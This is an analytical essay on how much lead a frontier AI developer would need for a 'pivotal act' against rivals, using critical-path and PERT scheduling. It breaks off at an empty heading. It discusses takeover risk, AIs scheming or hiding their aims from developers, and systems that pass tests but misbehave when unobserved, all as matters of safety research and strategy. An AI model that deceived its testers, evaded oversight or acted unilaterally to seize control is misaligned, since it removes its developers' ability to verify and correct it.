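# How much lead a decisive AI-enabled act would need, and how much lead frontier AI developers have

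## What the estimate is for and where the question came from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly every kind of intellectual work at least as well as people. Some researchers fear that developers will build a system well beyond that level before they know how to control its goals, and that the result could kill everyone. One developer's caution does not remove this danger, because a less careful developer may build an equally powerful system a few months later. This problem led to a proposal, which AI safety researchers have argued over for years, that the first careful developer should use its system to stop everyone else. A decisive act is an action of this kind, in which one actor uses AI to stop all rivals from building dangerous AI.

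The best-known version is the "pivotal act", a term from the circle around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded. The term spread quickly after MIRI released a set of conversations in 2021, according to *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* (2022), an essay against loose use of the term. The original definition is broader than a decisive act and covers any action that will make a large positive difference a billion years from now. One of MIRI's examples is running computer copies of fifty human researchers at 10,000 times normal speed. This would not stop any rival, but it would give the researchers more than 800 years to work on the problem in each calendar month.

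A decisive act has to finish before a rival catches up. The lead is the calendar time between the day one developer reaches a capability and the day the next one does. The required lead runs from the day the leader reaches the capability the act needs to the day its rivals can no longer proceed. The act is feasible only if

required lead < actual lead.

Suppose the work would take fourteen months and the nearest rival is nine months behind. For the last five months, the rival has a system as capable as the one the leader started with, and nothing obliges it to spend any time making that system safe. The inequality is hard to satisfy because a careless rival is dangerous as soon as it has such a system, when a careful leader still has months of work left.

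The work has five stages. Aligning the system means getting it to pursue the task its developers set, without causing catastrophic harm on the way. Verifying it means gathering enough evidence of this that somebody could responsibly rely on the system. Building means making whatever the act needs, whether software, machines or factories. Executing means carrying out the act. Enforcing means making sure nobody starts again, including anyone the act missed. Enforcement may last decades, but only the part before rivals are shut out counts towards the required lead.

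Some acts skip a stage. For example, an act carried out entirely in software requires little building. Enforcement is harder to skip, because an act that destroyed rivals' hardware but left chip factories free to replace it would only delay them. Some stages can also overlap, in which case the required lead is the duration of the longest chain of tasks that must follow one another, rather than the sum of all five durations.

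### Bostrom: the length of takeoff against the lag

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out an early form of the comparison in chapter 5 of *Superintelligence* (2014). He asked whether one project could get far enough ahead to dictate the future. He called that position a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a superiority in technology and other resources sufficient for complete world domination. He argued that the answer depends on how the lag between the front-runner and the next project compares with the length of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond human ability.

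If takeoff takes hours, days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before another begins. If it takes many years or decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time, and possibly none will ever have an overwhelming lead. For a takeoff of intermediate length, either outcome is possible.

For the lag, Bostrom turned to six races between the United States and the Soviet Union.

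| Technology | First | Second | Approximate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 months |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 | 36 months |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 months |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 month |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 months |
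| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 months |

(The fusion row looks inconsistent, apparently because the Soviet device of 1953 was a less advanced design. The first Soviet two-stage bomb followed in November 1955, three years after the American one.)

Bostrom concluded that lags of a few months to a few years are typical of strategically important technology projects, but the six gaps are clustered at the two ends of that range. Three are four months or less, three are three years or more, and the average, about 26 months, is not close to any of them. The short gaps are all in rocketry, where both countries already had large programmes under way. We cannot tell from six races within one rivalry which kind of gap AI will produce.

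Bostrom thought mathematical inventions might be a closer parallel, since they need no new facilities or equipment. Academics published two of the founding ideas of public-key cryptography in 1976 and 1978. British government cryptographers had known both ideas since the early 1970s, a lead of several years that outsiders learned about only much later.

Followers can also shorten a lag by espionage, by reading what the leader publishes, or by learning that an advance is possible. Bostrom doubted that these effects always get stronger as the gap widens. A follower that falls too far behind may be unable to use the leader's advances, and a leader far enough ahead may be able to stop leaks or sabotage its competitors.

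His most useful example here is a takeoff of moderate speed, in which getting from human level to strong superintelligence takes one year and the leader starts six months ahead. The leader could win outright even though the two projects overlap. Suppose that reaching the "crossover", the point at which the system contributes more to its own improvement than everyone outside it does, takes nine months, and that reaching strong superintelligence takes only three more. The leader reaches strong superintelligence in month 12. The follower, which started in month 6, reaches its own crossover in month 15. The lead in time is six months throughout, but the difference in ability becomes enormous.

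Bostrom thought this would let the leader permanently disable competing projects. He did not say how long disabling them would take, so an estimate of the required lead has to supply that figure.

Readers contested the argument early on. In the comments on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an instalment of an online reading group on the book, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed that very fast change could give one project a decisive advantage, especially if it took the world by surprise. Otherwise, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. He thought a project with a billion-dollar budget could become a thousand times more productive and still be smaller than the world's militaries. Grace added that before the crossover most improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that it is improving about as fast.

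Daniel Kokotajlo later tried to extend the argument to a slower takeoff, something like the Industrial Revolution at ten to a hundred times the speed. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explained that one of his key arguments had an important flaw and offered a repaired version with an adjusted conclusion.

The American nuclear monopoly, which lasted 49 months, is the closest thing to a historical test. Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann were among those who favoured launching or threatening a first strike during that period. In 1946 the United States government instead proposed the Baruch Plan, under which it would have given up its bombs and put nuclear technology under an international agency, but Stalin rejected it.

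It is doubtful that the harsher course would have worked. One member of Grace's reading group thought that a few bombs, quickly replenished, could have won the United States control of the world. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived losing a very large part of its territory and most of its manufacturing in 1941 and 1942, and had good air defences by 1945. On that view, even a four-year lead in the decisive technology was not enough, because the stages after invention would have taken longer than four years or failed.

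### Three months, two years, and "more than a year"

Yudkowsky gave figures for the window in a September 2021 online question-and-answer session with mostly anonymous guests, which MIRI published as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* (2021). He said that even a handful of well-coordinated projects could not at present stop somebody else from building AGI and killing everyone "3 months or 2 years later". In a conversation with the researcher Richard Ngo that month, he described the window as the best case, in which very few actors have AGI and can still choose not to scale it up to a lethal level.

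One of the anonymous guests restated Yudkowsky's position as an inequality. The nearest competitor is at most N years behind, with N less than two, and a team that can already build an unaligned AGI needs longer than N years to build an aligned one. Yudkowsky did not dispute the summary. In the scenario he then sketched, DeepMind builds AGI first, another company follows a year later, and after two years the technology begins to reach Facebook's AI laboratory, hobbyists, and intelligence agencies stealing code from one another.

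He didn't derive either figure from data, but he gave a reason for the short end. A developer who starts keeping secrets only in the final months, when success is obvious, has already revealed nearly everything a competitor needs, so the next group takes perhaps three more months. A lead towards the long end would require a good deal of unpublished work beforehand.

A third figure comes from *Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn their lead*, which Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, wrote in 2017 and posted in 2022. He imagines a team that could have its system improving itself within a year if it abandoned caution, and lists discoveries that would make a careful team stop and redesign large parts of its system. Many of these discoveries would each delay the team by months. A comment published with the list concludes that humanity needs a highly safety-conscious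 group with "more than a year of lead time" and security good enough to keep that lead.

Soares warned against treating his list as a representative sample, and he expected the real difficulty to come earlier and be worse. Taken at face value, though, a requirement of more than a year is in the middle of Yudkowsky's range of three months to two years. The inequality would therefore fail across a good part of that range, even before counting the time needed to build or carry out anything.

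More recent writing about rivalry between states has kept the same form. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner estimates that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be militarily decisive. His estimate is for winning a war, and a decisive act may need a longer or shorter lead.

### The dispute over acting alone

In two 2022 essays, Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, agreed that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the world lets other AGI projects continue after the first safe one, somebody will probably build an unsafe one eventually. But he rejected the inference that the first developer should therefore shut the others down by force.

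Part of his argument is that the intention itself causes problems years before anyone acts on it. A company that plans to disable its competitors has to recruit people willing to accept that plan. Outsiders will not trust it, and as it grows its staff will trust one another less. If it obtains a powerful system, it will feel pressure to use it quickly. Rivals who learn of the plan, for instance from departing employees, have reason to fear for their property and even their safety, and so to race harder and take more risks. The plan can therefore shorten the lead it needs to satisfy the inequality.

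Critch also thought the argument overlooked how people outside the company could help. Before a company has AGI, it will probably have other startling capabilities, and it can show these to influential skeptics, who can then help to regulate AI. He did think humanity should have some means of forcibly shutting down runaway AI in an emergency, but that AGI developers were the wrong people to build it.

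Critch's alternative, which he set out in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), is a pivotal process, in which many actors reach the same outcome through distributed steps such as agreements, regulation and shared safety work. He claimed that this is safer and more practical than a single institution doing everything, but he did not predict that it would succeed.

Yudkowsky argues that gentler measures are not enough because they leave the next developer free to carry on. In his view, people cannot stop every rival with the means they have now, so the act requires a system that can do things its makers could not work out for themselves, and such a system is too powerful to be safe through weakness. A harmless system that improves public debate may be welcome, but it would not stop another laboratory from destroying the world six months later. His usual example of the power required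 is destroying all the world's advanced AI chips, though he calls this a mild overestimate of what is needed and says he does not advocate it.

He replied that Critch's proposal for a shared emergency capability sounded impossible in real life. He challenged Critch to get gain-of-function research (the deliberate enhancement of pathogens) banned, which ought to be far easier.

Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, added that a cautious course can be less likely to cause a disaster and still be more likely to be followed by one, if the delay gives a careless project time to cause it. The two sides tend to blur this distinction. A commenter on *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* objected to the term itself, arguing that it draws an artificial line through the range of possible actions and encourages heroics, which is mostly not how people make complex systems safer.

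A time estimate can settle part of this dispute. If an act requires a three-year lead and no developer is ever more than one year ahead, no developer can carry it out, and nobody needs to decide whether it would have been justified. But the estimate can't help decide whether an act that fits within a developer's lead would be wrong, illegitimate, or a terrible gamble on a system its makers have misjudged.

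The act may also fail for reasons other than lack of time. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, argues that even an early superintelligence would struggle to neutralise all of a rival's nuclear weapons, and that dozens of warheads might survive. Rivals can also react to the lead itself. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027* (2025), the blogger Scott Alexander imagines that the United States is on course to reach superintelligence three months before China and that both governments know it. He asks whether China would give in or do something drastic, such as striking American data centres. If it did strike, the time available would run out before China had built its own superintelligence.

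A pivotal process has a different deadline. It must take hold before the first careless developer reaches a dangerous capability. Because it needs no AGI, it can start years before then, and the lead between developers does not limit how long it may take. If every plausible act turned out to need a longer lead than any developer has, that would be a reason to start the process early. It would not show that the process will work, which Yudkowsky denies.

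## Listing the tasks and finding the longest chain

Engineers planning a chemical plant or a ship often use the critical path method, and an analyst can do the same for a decisive act. The analyst first lists the tasks and, for each one, estimates how long it will take and notes which other tasks must finish before it can start. The critical path is the chain of dependent tasks that takes the longest in total, and the project cannot finish before that chain does.

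The method began just before Christmas 1956, when the chemical company DuPont asked one of its engineers, Morgan Walker, to look into scheduling. Kelley, Walker and Sayer (1989), in *The origins of CPM*, recall that several friends told Walker nothing could be done and that accepting was political suicide. In January 1957 Walker turned to James Kelley, a mathematician at the computer maker Remington Rand Univac. By the end of July the two companies could use a UNIVAC I computer to schedule a small mixing and packaging plant with 61 jobs. DuPont later used the method to plan maintenance shutdowns at its Louisville plant and cut the average downtime by about a quarter. The extra output in the first year more than paid for the development work.

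### A network with five tasks

Suppose that on day zero a developer reaches the capability an act needs. The durations here are round numbers for illustration, not estimates. Aligning the system takes six months, and verifying it takes three more. Building takes 12 months and preparing to enforce the result takes six, and both can start on day zero. Carrying out the act takes one month and has to wait for everything else. Done one after another, the five tasks would take 28 months.

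The first calculation, the forward pass, runs from the start of the network to its end:

earliest finish = latest of the predecessors' earliest finishes + the task's own duration.

Alignment and enforcement preparation can finish in month 6, verification in month 9, and building in month 12. Execution has to wait for all four, so it runs from month 12 to month 13. The required lead is therefore 13 months, less than half the serial total.

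The backward pass starts from month 13 and shows how late each task could finish without delaying the end. A task must finish by the time the next one has to start, and if several tasks depend on it, it must finish in time for the one that has to start first. Execution has to start by month 12, so verification can finish as late as month 12, and alignment as late as month 9. The gap between a task's earliest and latest finish is its float.

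| Task | Duration (months) | Waits for | Earliest finish | Latest finish | Float |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Align | 6 | nothing | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| Verify | 3 | align | 9 | 12 | 3 |
| Build | 12 | nothing | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Prepare enforcement | 6 | nothing | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| Execute | 1 | verify, build, prepare | 13 | 13 | 0 |

The critical path is building and then execution, the tasks with no float. Alignment and verification share three months of float, so if alignment runs three months late, verification has none left.

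Shortening alignment would save no time here, however important alignment is. Shortening the build would save time, but only until alignment and verification become the critical path. If the developer halves the build from 12 months to six, execution still has to wait for verification to finish in month 9, so the act finishes in month 10. Cutting six months from the build therefore reduces the lead needed by only three months. To reduce it further, the developer would have to shorten alignment or verification. If it also halves alignment, all three chains take six months and the act finishes in month 7.

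*Linear programming* (Swanson, 1973) gives the general rule that speeding up a task shortens a project only if the task is on the critical path, and that doing so may make a parallel path critical. Kelley and colleagues report that before the DuPont work, managers who suspected a delay commonly put more workers on the whole project. A test in September 1957 showed that choosing which jobs to speed up could cut almost a month from the small plant's schedule at trivial extra cost.

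### Starting and stopping the clock

The answer also depends on what the analyst counts as the start and the finish. In its 2015 scheduling guide, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US federal programmes, advises planners to give every project a single start and a single finish, and to get everyone affected to agree on which final actions complete the work.

The required lead for a decisive act is defined as the time from when the AI system has the capability to when rivals are shut out. The system may still be unsafe when that period begins, so alignment and verification come after the start.

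Work finished before day zero uses up none of the developer's lead. If the developer had already done eight of the 12 months of building, four would remain, and the act would finish in month 10. This assumes that the early work did not slow progress towards the capability. If the developer moved researchers into planning factories and therefore reached the capability two months later, it would have lost two months of lead to save three.

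Starting the count too late makes the act look much too easy. A developer that starts counting in month 9, when it has a verified system, will conclude that it needs only four months, although its rival has already been catching up for nine. Starting too early has the opposite effect. If the analyst counts from the day the project got its funding, say two years before day zero, the total comes to 37 months, but for most of that time the leader did not have the capability either.

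Analysts must measure the actual lead at the capability the act requires, because a developer nine months ahead with an earlier, weaker system may be more or less than nine months ahead with a system that can carry it out. If a rival's system becomes dangerous before it could carry out such an act itself, the time available is shorter than the lead.

The finish must be defined just as carefully. In the example, rivals are shut out as soon as execution ends, because the preparations for enforcement are complete by then. Suppose instead that the act disabled every known project in month 13, but inspectors needed four more months to find the ones it had missed. The required lead would then be 17 months. Enforcement after that point does not add to the required lead. GAO classes this kind of continuing oversight as "level of effort", meaning work with no finished product, and tells schedulers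 to keep it off the critical path.

Vague milestones cause trouble too. In the late 1950s the US Navy was developing Polaris, a nuclear missile for submarines, and had to coordinate many contractors. Its *Program Evaluation Research Task, Summary Report, Phase 1* (1958) reports that milestones such as "successful test" could mean one thing to the Navy's managers and another to the contractors. The milestone "system verified" could be misunderstood in the same way unless the developer has decided in advance what evidence would count.

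### Estimating durations that nobody knows

The same Navy report introduced PERT, later known as the Program Evaluation and Review Technique, which deals with uncertain durations. A team from the Navy, the consultants Booz, Allen & Hamilton and the missile maker Lockheed started work on it in January 1958. Kelley and Walker did not hear of the project until early 1959 and believe the Navy developed it independently. They later borrowed PERT's term "critical path" for what they had called the "main chain".

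The Navy wanted a method for research, where planners have few similar projects to learn from. Malcolm and colleagues (1959), in *Application of a Technique for Research and Development Program Evaluation*, explain that the responsible technical staff supply the time estimates. For each task they give an optimistic time *a*, a most likely time *m* and a pessimistic time *b*. PERT converts these into a mean and a standard deviation, which measures how far the actual time is likely to stray from the mean:

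mean = (*a* + 4*m* + *b*) / 6

standard deviation = (*b* − *a*) / 6

The five durations in the example could be the means of estimates like these:

| Task | Optimistic | Most likely | Pessimistic | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Align | 3 | 5 | 13 | 6 | 1.7 |
| Verify | 1 | 2 | 9 | 3 | 1.3 |
| Build | 8 | 11 | 20 | 12 | 2.0 |
| Prepare enforcement | 3 | 6 | 9 | 6 | 1.0 |
| Execute | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.2 |

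Using the most likely times would give a critical path of 12 months instead of 13. The most likely time is lower than the average for a task that can run very late but can't finish very early, and much research is like that.

The means of the tasks in a chain add up, and so do the variances (the squares of the standard deviations), provided that a delay in one task doesn't change the chance of a delay in the next. Alignment and verification together have a mean of nine months and a standard deviation of about 2.1 months. To find the chance of meeting a deadline, the Navy compared the deadline with the expected finish and looked up the difference in a table of the normal, bell-shaped distribution. In its worked example, the expected finish was week 92, with a variance of 38, and the deadline was week 82, so the chance of finishing on time was about 5%.

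The pessimistic time is the hardest to estimate. The U.S. Navy team suggested using a time that perhaps one in a hundred similar tasks would take, leaving out "acts of God" such as wrecks and unusual strikes. If every expert expects a research project to succeed, the estimate should leave out its failure too. If the experts disagree, the pessimistic time should allow for failing once and starting over.

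Experts disagree about alignment, so this rule applies to it. If a fresh start raised the pessimistic time from 13 months to 25, the mean would rise from six months to eight and the standard deviation from 1.7 to 3.7. The float on the alignment chain would fall from three months to one. The Navy team thought that estimating the time assuming success, and stating the probability of success separately, also deserved serious consideration. That may suit alignment better, since a second attempt could fail like the first.

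The formulas are approximations. *An Analytical Study of the PERT Assumptions* (MacCrimmon and Ryavec, 1964) traces errors in single tasks to the assumed shape of the distribution, the two formulas, and imprecise estimates by the people asked. Imprecise estimates are probably the most serious of these for a decisive act, because nobody has ever aligned or verified the kind of system it needs.

### Why several chains finish later than the longest one

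Another bias would remain even if every estimate were right. Suppose that two chains must both finish before the act can go ahead, and that each independently takes either 10 or 14 months, with equal odds. Each chain takes 12 months on average, but both finish in month 10 only one time in four. Otherwise the developer has to wait until month 14. The expected finish is therefore month 13, a month later than the average for either chain, and a third chain of the same kind would make it month 13.5.

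Schedulers call this merge bias. GAO illustrates it with two series of tests, each with a 60% chance of finishing on time. The chance that both finish on time is 36%, and adding a third series lowers it to 22%.

This matters more when the float is small. In the five-task example, the build takes 12 months on average and the alignment chain takes nine. If both are normally distributed, the alignment chain finishes after the build about 15% of the time, which moves the expected end of the act from 13 months to about 13.2. If the alignment chain also averaged 12 months, with the same spread, the expected end would be about 14.2 months. A developer that shortens its longest chain until it is only as long as the others will therefore save less time than it cuts from that chain's average length.

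The chance of success is a better guide than the average. A lead of exactly 13 months would be long enough only about 46% of the time, even though it looks sufficient on the simple calculation. A 90% chance requires a lead of between 15 and 16 months. Street argues in *Selective Reduction of Activity Time Uncertainty* (2007) that managers with a firm deadline may reasonably prefer a plan with a longer average duration but less variation. He also finds that they can improve their odds by working on tasks off the critical path.

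The original PERT calculation left out merge bias. An appendix to the Navy report correctly defines the time of a merging event as the latest of the random times leading to it, but the worked calculation keeps only the path with the longest expected time. *A Statistical Theory for PERT Critical Path Analysis* (1966) says such shortcuts are known to produce optimistic completion dates and identify the wrong critical path.

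A computer can avoid the shortcut by drawing a random duration for every task, finding the finish date, and repeating this thousands of times. GAO did this for a veterans' hospital under construction in Las Vegas, with 6,098 tasks in the schedule. The official deadline was 29 August 2011. The simulation put the chance of finishing even by 20 October at less than 1%, and gave 1 March 2012 as the date with even odds. The government accepted the building on 14 December 2011. The simulation was right that the deadline was unrealistic, but it was too pessimistic about the delay. (It assumed that managers would take no further steps to reduce the risks, which may explain part of the error.)

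These calculations usually treat task durations as independent, which *Alternatives to PERT for stochastic network analysis* lists among the standard assumptions for network models. Street points out that shared resources and workers' skills can make tasks run late together. This seems likely for a decisive act, because the same AI system may do much of the work in every chain. If both chains in the two-chain example were always fast or slow together, the merge bias would disappear and the expected finish would return to month 12. But shared delays within a single chain make its total duration less predictable. If alignment and verification always ran late together, the standard deviation of their chain would be 3.0 months instead of 2.1.

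### How to spot a bad network

Two people can draw different networks from the same facts. Kelley and Walker, who began teaching the method in 1959, gave their classes a list of 16 jobs and their durations. A class of 20 to 30 people typically produced nine or ten different networks, with total times ranging from 270 to 380 hours. Kelley and colleagues concluded that nobody can consistently construct the best schedule. Some differences are legitimate choices about how to do the work, but others are mistakes, which often leave visible signs.

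**Missing tasks.** A missing task often shows up as a gap in the critical path, where one task ends and the next starts weeks later for no stated reason. Planners are especially likely to leave out reviews, permits and other work that somebody else does. GAO found that the schedule for an Army logistics system omitted government testing after December 2010. The five-task network similarly allows no time for deciding whether to go ahead. If that decision took two months and had to follow all the preparations, the required lead would be 15 months.

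**Hidden dependencies.** The usual sign of a hidden dependency is an implausibly large float. In one air traffic control programme, GAO found that 325 of the 481 remaining tasks appeared to have more than 1,000 days to spare. In the five-task network, enforcement preparation has six months of float, so the analyst should ask whether it could really start six months late and what it needs before it can start. If the monitoring tools have to run on the verified system, preparation cannot begin until month 9, and the act finishes in month 16. If building had to wait for a verified system, the act would take 22 months.

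Some dependencies run in both directions. For example, verification may reveal a fault that requires more alignment work. A critical path network can't contain a loop, because no event can come before itself, so the planner has to add the second round as extra tasks. With two more months of alignment and three more of verification, that chain would take 14 months and the act would take 15.

**A schedule can count the same team twice.** The dates can look reasonable, and the mistake appears only when somebody adds up the people or machines needed in each period. An early schedule for the Dow Chemical Company called for nearly 150 boilermakers at its peak, when the area had only about 50. GAO found the same mistake in a plan for surveillance equipment on the Arizona border. Officials had assumed that staff would be dedicated to one project, but the projects shared contracting officers and other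 staff, which contributed to delays.

Sharing need not cause a long delay if the planner uses the float well. Kelley and Walker studied a submarine overhaul that needed 259 workers at its peak. They found that cutting the peak by a quarter caused almost no delay, while halving it made the project 19% longer. In the five-task example, suppose the developer has too few chips to run alignment experiments at the same time as the engineering simulations needed for the first four months of building. If alignment goes first, building starts in month 6 and the act finishes in month 19. If the simulations go first, alignment starts in month 4, its chain uses up the three months of float, and the act finishes in month 14.

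## Estimating the time to align the system and verify it

In the five-task network, alignment took six months and verification three, but those were illustrative round numbers. Several researchers have published figures relevant to the real durations. Some estimate how long the work would take, while others describe how long a developer might have, or ought to have. An analyst who confuses the two could conclude that nine months is enough merely because somebody wrote a plan for a company with nine months.

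### Fifty per cent longer, or two years

Yudkowsky made the best-known claim about the work itself in 2017, in *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, on Arbital, a website for explaining technical subjects. He compared two projects with the same ideas about AI and similar computing power. One takes every possible shortcut and produces an unaligned superintelligence. The other hurries where it can, but takes enough care to keep its chance of success above 25%. He proposed that the careful project will normally need at least 50% more serial time or two more years, whichever is less. Serial time is the calendar time needed for steps that must happen one after another.

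If the corner-cutting project takes *T* years, then

minimum extra time = the smaller of 0.5*T* and 2 years.

| Corner-cutting project | 50% of that time | Minimum extra time | Careful project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 6 months | 6 months | at least 1.5 years |
| 4 years | 2 years | 2 years | at least 6 years |
| 8 years | 4 years | 2 years | at least 10 years |

The two-year figure applies only to projects longer than four years. It limits what Yudkowsky asked readers to accept, but alignment could still take much longer.

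A careful project would spend some of the extra time before day zero, for example on a design that people can inspect, so the extra time is not quite the same as the time for alignment and verification after day zero. This makes little difference in a race, because a month of delay before day zero uses up as much of the developer's lead as a month of work afterwards.

Yudkowsky's evidence is mostly analogy. Engineers check a space probe with unusual care because nobody can repair it after launch. NASA has produced almost bug-free code for some projects, at 100 times the usual cost per line by his estimate. These examples make some delay very plausible, but we can't infer from them how long it would be for AI, and a hundredfold cost need not mean a hundredfold delay.

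His list of specific causes is more useful for drawing up a schedule. A careful team has to build tools to monitor the system. It may have to keep the system off rented computers and involve people in major decisions, which limits how fast everything else can go. It also has to stop and investigate surprises that a careless team would patch over. A comment published with the proposition suggests that any experienced software manager would doubt that all this could take only 1.5 times as long as cutting every corner.

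Because the threshold is only 25%, the careful project in the comparison may still have almost a three-in-four chance of failing. A developer that wanted to be 90% sure before doing something irreversible would presumably need longer.

### How much time the published plans assume

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, sorts plans by how much political will there is to slow down. Plan A has strong international cooperation and about ten years for safety work. In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. In Plan C, the leading company has only its lead of two to nine months. Plan D relies on a small team inside a company that gives it little support, and in Plan E hardly anybody tries to reduce the risk.

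These are the times that each level of political will might provide. Greenblatt did not show that any of them is enough to align and verify a system, and his estimates of the risk of AI takeover range from 7% under Plan A to 75% under Plan E. Plan C is closest to the situation of a decisive act, since one developer has to manage with the lead it already has.

Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, have since worked out Plan C in more detail. According to *Distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, they assume a lead of one to 12 months. The company keeps improving its AI until the system could take over AI and safety research if it were aligned. Then the company pauses and spends most of its lead on making the system trustworthy. The two researchers say an AI takeover is arguably the most likely result. They recommend the plan as the best use of a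 short lead, but they don't think a lead that short is safe.

The AI Futures Project would prefer much more time. In its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026), the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Larsen, in Axios' *First look* (2026), described the aim as spreading development over many years, maybe a decade, instead of one year. The group also wants that decade for other reasons, such as giving governments time to deal with job losses and concentrated power, so we can't treat it as an estimate of how long alignment alone would take.

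Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, imagined a leading AI company called Magma in *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (2022). Magma has between six months and two years to take special precautions before anyone else is likely to deploy transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change the world drastically. Karnofsky assumed this window to explore what a company could do with it, and concluded that the risk of misaligned AI would be serious but not inevitable.

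Karnofsky's window also starts before day zero, because Magma expects to be able to build the system within a year but has not built it yet. If building it took the full year, a two-year window would leave one year for work on the finished system, and a six-month window would end before the system existed.

Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* gives a figure closer to the duration of the work. In it, Greenblatt discusses handing AIs nearly all the work of building their successors, managing outside risks and making strategic decisions. He thinks people would need "at least a few months" to make this safe. After a good start, he tentatively gives the AIs a better than 90% chance of managing the remaining risks with a small or moderate further lead, such as one month.

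If "a few" means three, the total is about four months. Even on Greenblatt's figures, a Plan C company with a two-month lead would have too little time, unless its AIs gained more after the handover. A company with a nine-month lead would have time to spare. But his "few months" is a minimum for a rushed effort, and he mostly assumes that somebody has separately dealt with scheming, in which an AI hides its real aims from its developers. An estimate for the whole of alignment must also include the time needed to deal with scheming.

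### Which research more people can share

Adding researchers, or running thousands of copies of an AI researcher, might not help a developer that is short of time. Nate Soares explained why in *A note about differential technological development*. He imagined that alignment requires 1,000 person-years of research. People can do 900 of these in separate five-year pieces, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 consist of four pieces that take 25 years each, however many people work on them.

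Even if all four long serial pieces can run in parallel, the project takes at least 25 years. The shareable work is 90% of the labour, but it could slip by 20 years without delaying the project. Soares pointed out that if AGI were 26 years away, bringing it forward by two years would be fatal in this example, even if the same research completed all 900 years of shareable work. He made up the numbers to illustrate the argument, so they shouldn't go into a schedule. An analyst needs to know how long the longest serial piece would take.

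Soares thought that close observation of existing systems is fairly easy to divide among researchers, while work that depends on finding the right concepts is mostly serial. One of his readers added that even interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, may have serial parts, such as working out how best to do it. The table applies the same distinction to the testing and monitoring that Karnofsky wanted Magma to do.

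| Easier to share | Mostly serial |
|---|---|
| Recording how existing models behave | Developing a theory of how a mind comes to have goals |
| Examining a model's internal workings with a known method | Finding a method that works |
| Searching for inputs that make the system misbehave | Deciding what evidence would show that the system is safe |
| Building monitoring tools and fixing known faults | Rethinking the approach when a fault shows that it was wrong |

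Another reader objected that Soares had taken his examples from mathematics and theory, where work is unusually serial. Engineering work is much easier to divide, as rapid technical progress in wartime suggests. A reply in the same discussion accepted this for problems that people already know how to approach, but argued that alignment has not reached that stage. Once someone finds a workable framework, a developer could have an enormous number of engineers work on it in parallel.

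This disagreement affects the schedule more than most others. If current methods are basically sound, the remaining work is largely engineering, and more researchers or AIs can shorten it considerably. But if the field still lacks a central idea, nobody knows how to estimate how long finding it would take.

AIs could also help with serial work by thinking faster. Redwood Research describes AIs running at perhaps 50 times human speed, which would turn 25 years of serial thought into six months if they never had to wait for people or experiments. AIs could become better researchers too. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that progress could be slower because research is hard to divide among many copies, but it allows that each copy could acquire better "research taste", a sense of which ideas are worth pursuing, much faster than people can.

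But until people have verified the AIs, they have to check the AIs' work. A flawed theory of alignment from an AI that is secretly misaligned, or just mistaken, could be worse than no theory. The roadmap therefore predicts that human understanding will limit the pace during the pause. It argues that a smarter AI would not speed up the research much, because the company would have to hold the AI back until people caught up.

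### Why testing is hard to hurry

Verification has to wait for alignment, because no one can test the system people will rely on until it exists. A developer can save time by preparing tests on earlier models and discarding the tests that don't work, but this doesn't establish whether the final system is safe. An earlier model might have lacked the ability to deceive its testers, for instance, or might have failed for reasons that no longer apply.

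A passed test is also weaker evidence than it looks. Karnofsky explained that simply punishing bad behaviour whenever it appears may teach the system to wait until it can misbehave without consequences. Such a system would behave well in every test its developers can devise, so running more of the same tests would reveal nothing new. The developers need another method, perhaps examining the system's internal workings, and they have to check that method on cases where they already know the answer.

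Some faults take time to appear. Redwood Research considers projects that run for months, with thousands to hundreds of thousands of copies of an AI working together. Over that time, the copies might drift from their original aims or lead one another into false beliefs. A one-week test could miss a fault that normally appears in the third month. Faster AIs would do more thinking in that week, but they could not speed up a factory's production or a government's response to their proposals.

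Developers can't rehearse the most important task at full scale either, because it is irreversible. They can test how a system plans, how it handles unexpected events, and whether it stops when told to, but only on smaller and safer tasks. They then have to infer from those tests how the system would behave in the real task, and show that the inference is sound.

People also have to design the tests and interpret the results, which takes judgement. Greenblatt expects this to be "a huge mess" if a developer has only a few months, and much easier with a few years. AI could write many of the tests, but it is harder to let the AI decide which results to trust, because the tests are meant to check whether the AI itself is trustworthy.

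Finally, if the system fails a test, the developer has to do more alignment work and test it again. Suppose that each round of testing takes two months, each repair takes two months, and the system has an even chance of passing each round. On average, the developer then needs two rounds of testing with one repair between them, which takes six months. There is a one-in-eight chance that the system fails the first three rounds, in which case the process takes at least 14 months.

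The later rounds also tend to be less informative, because a developer that repairs the system until it passes a test may have fixed only the behaviour that the test detects. The developer should therefore keep some tests in reserve or write new ones after each failure, and the schedule should allow time for this extra work.

### What today's safety assessments can tell us

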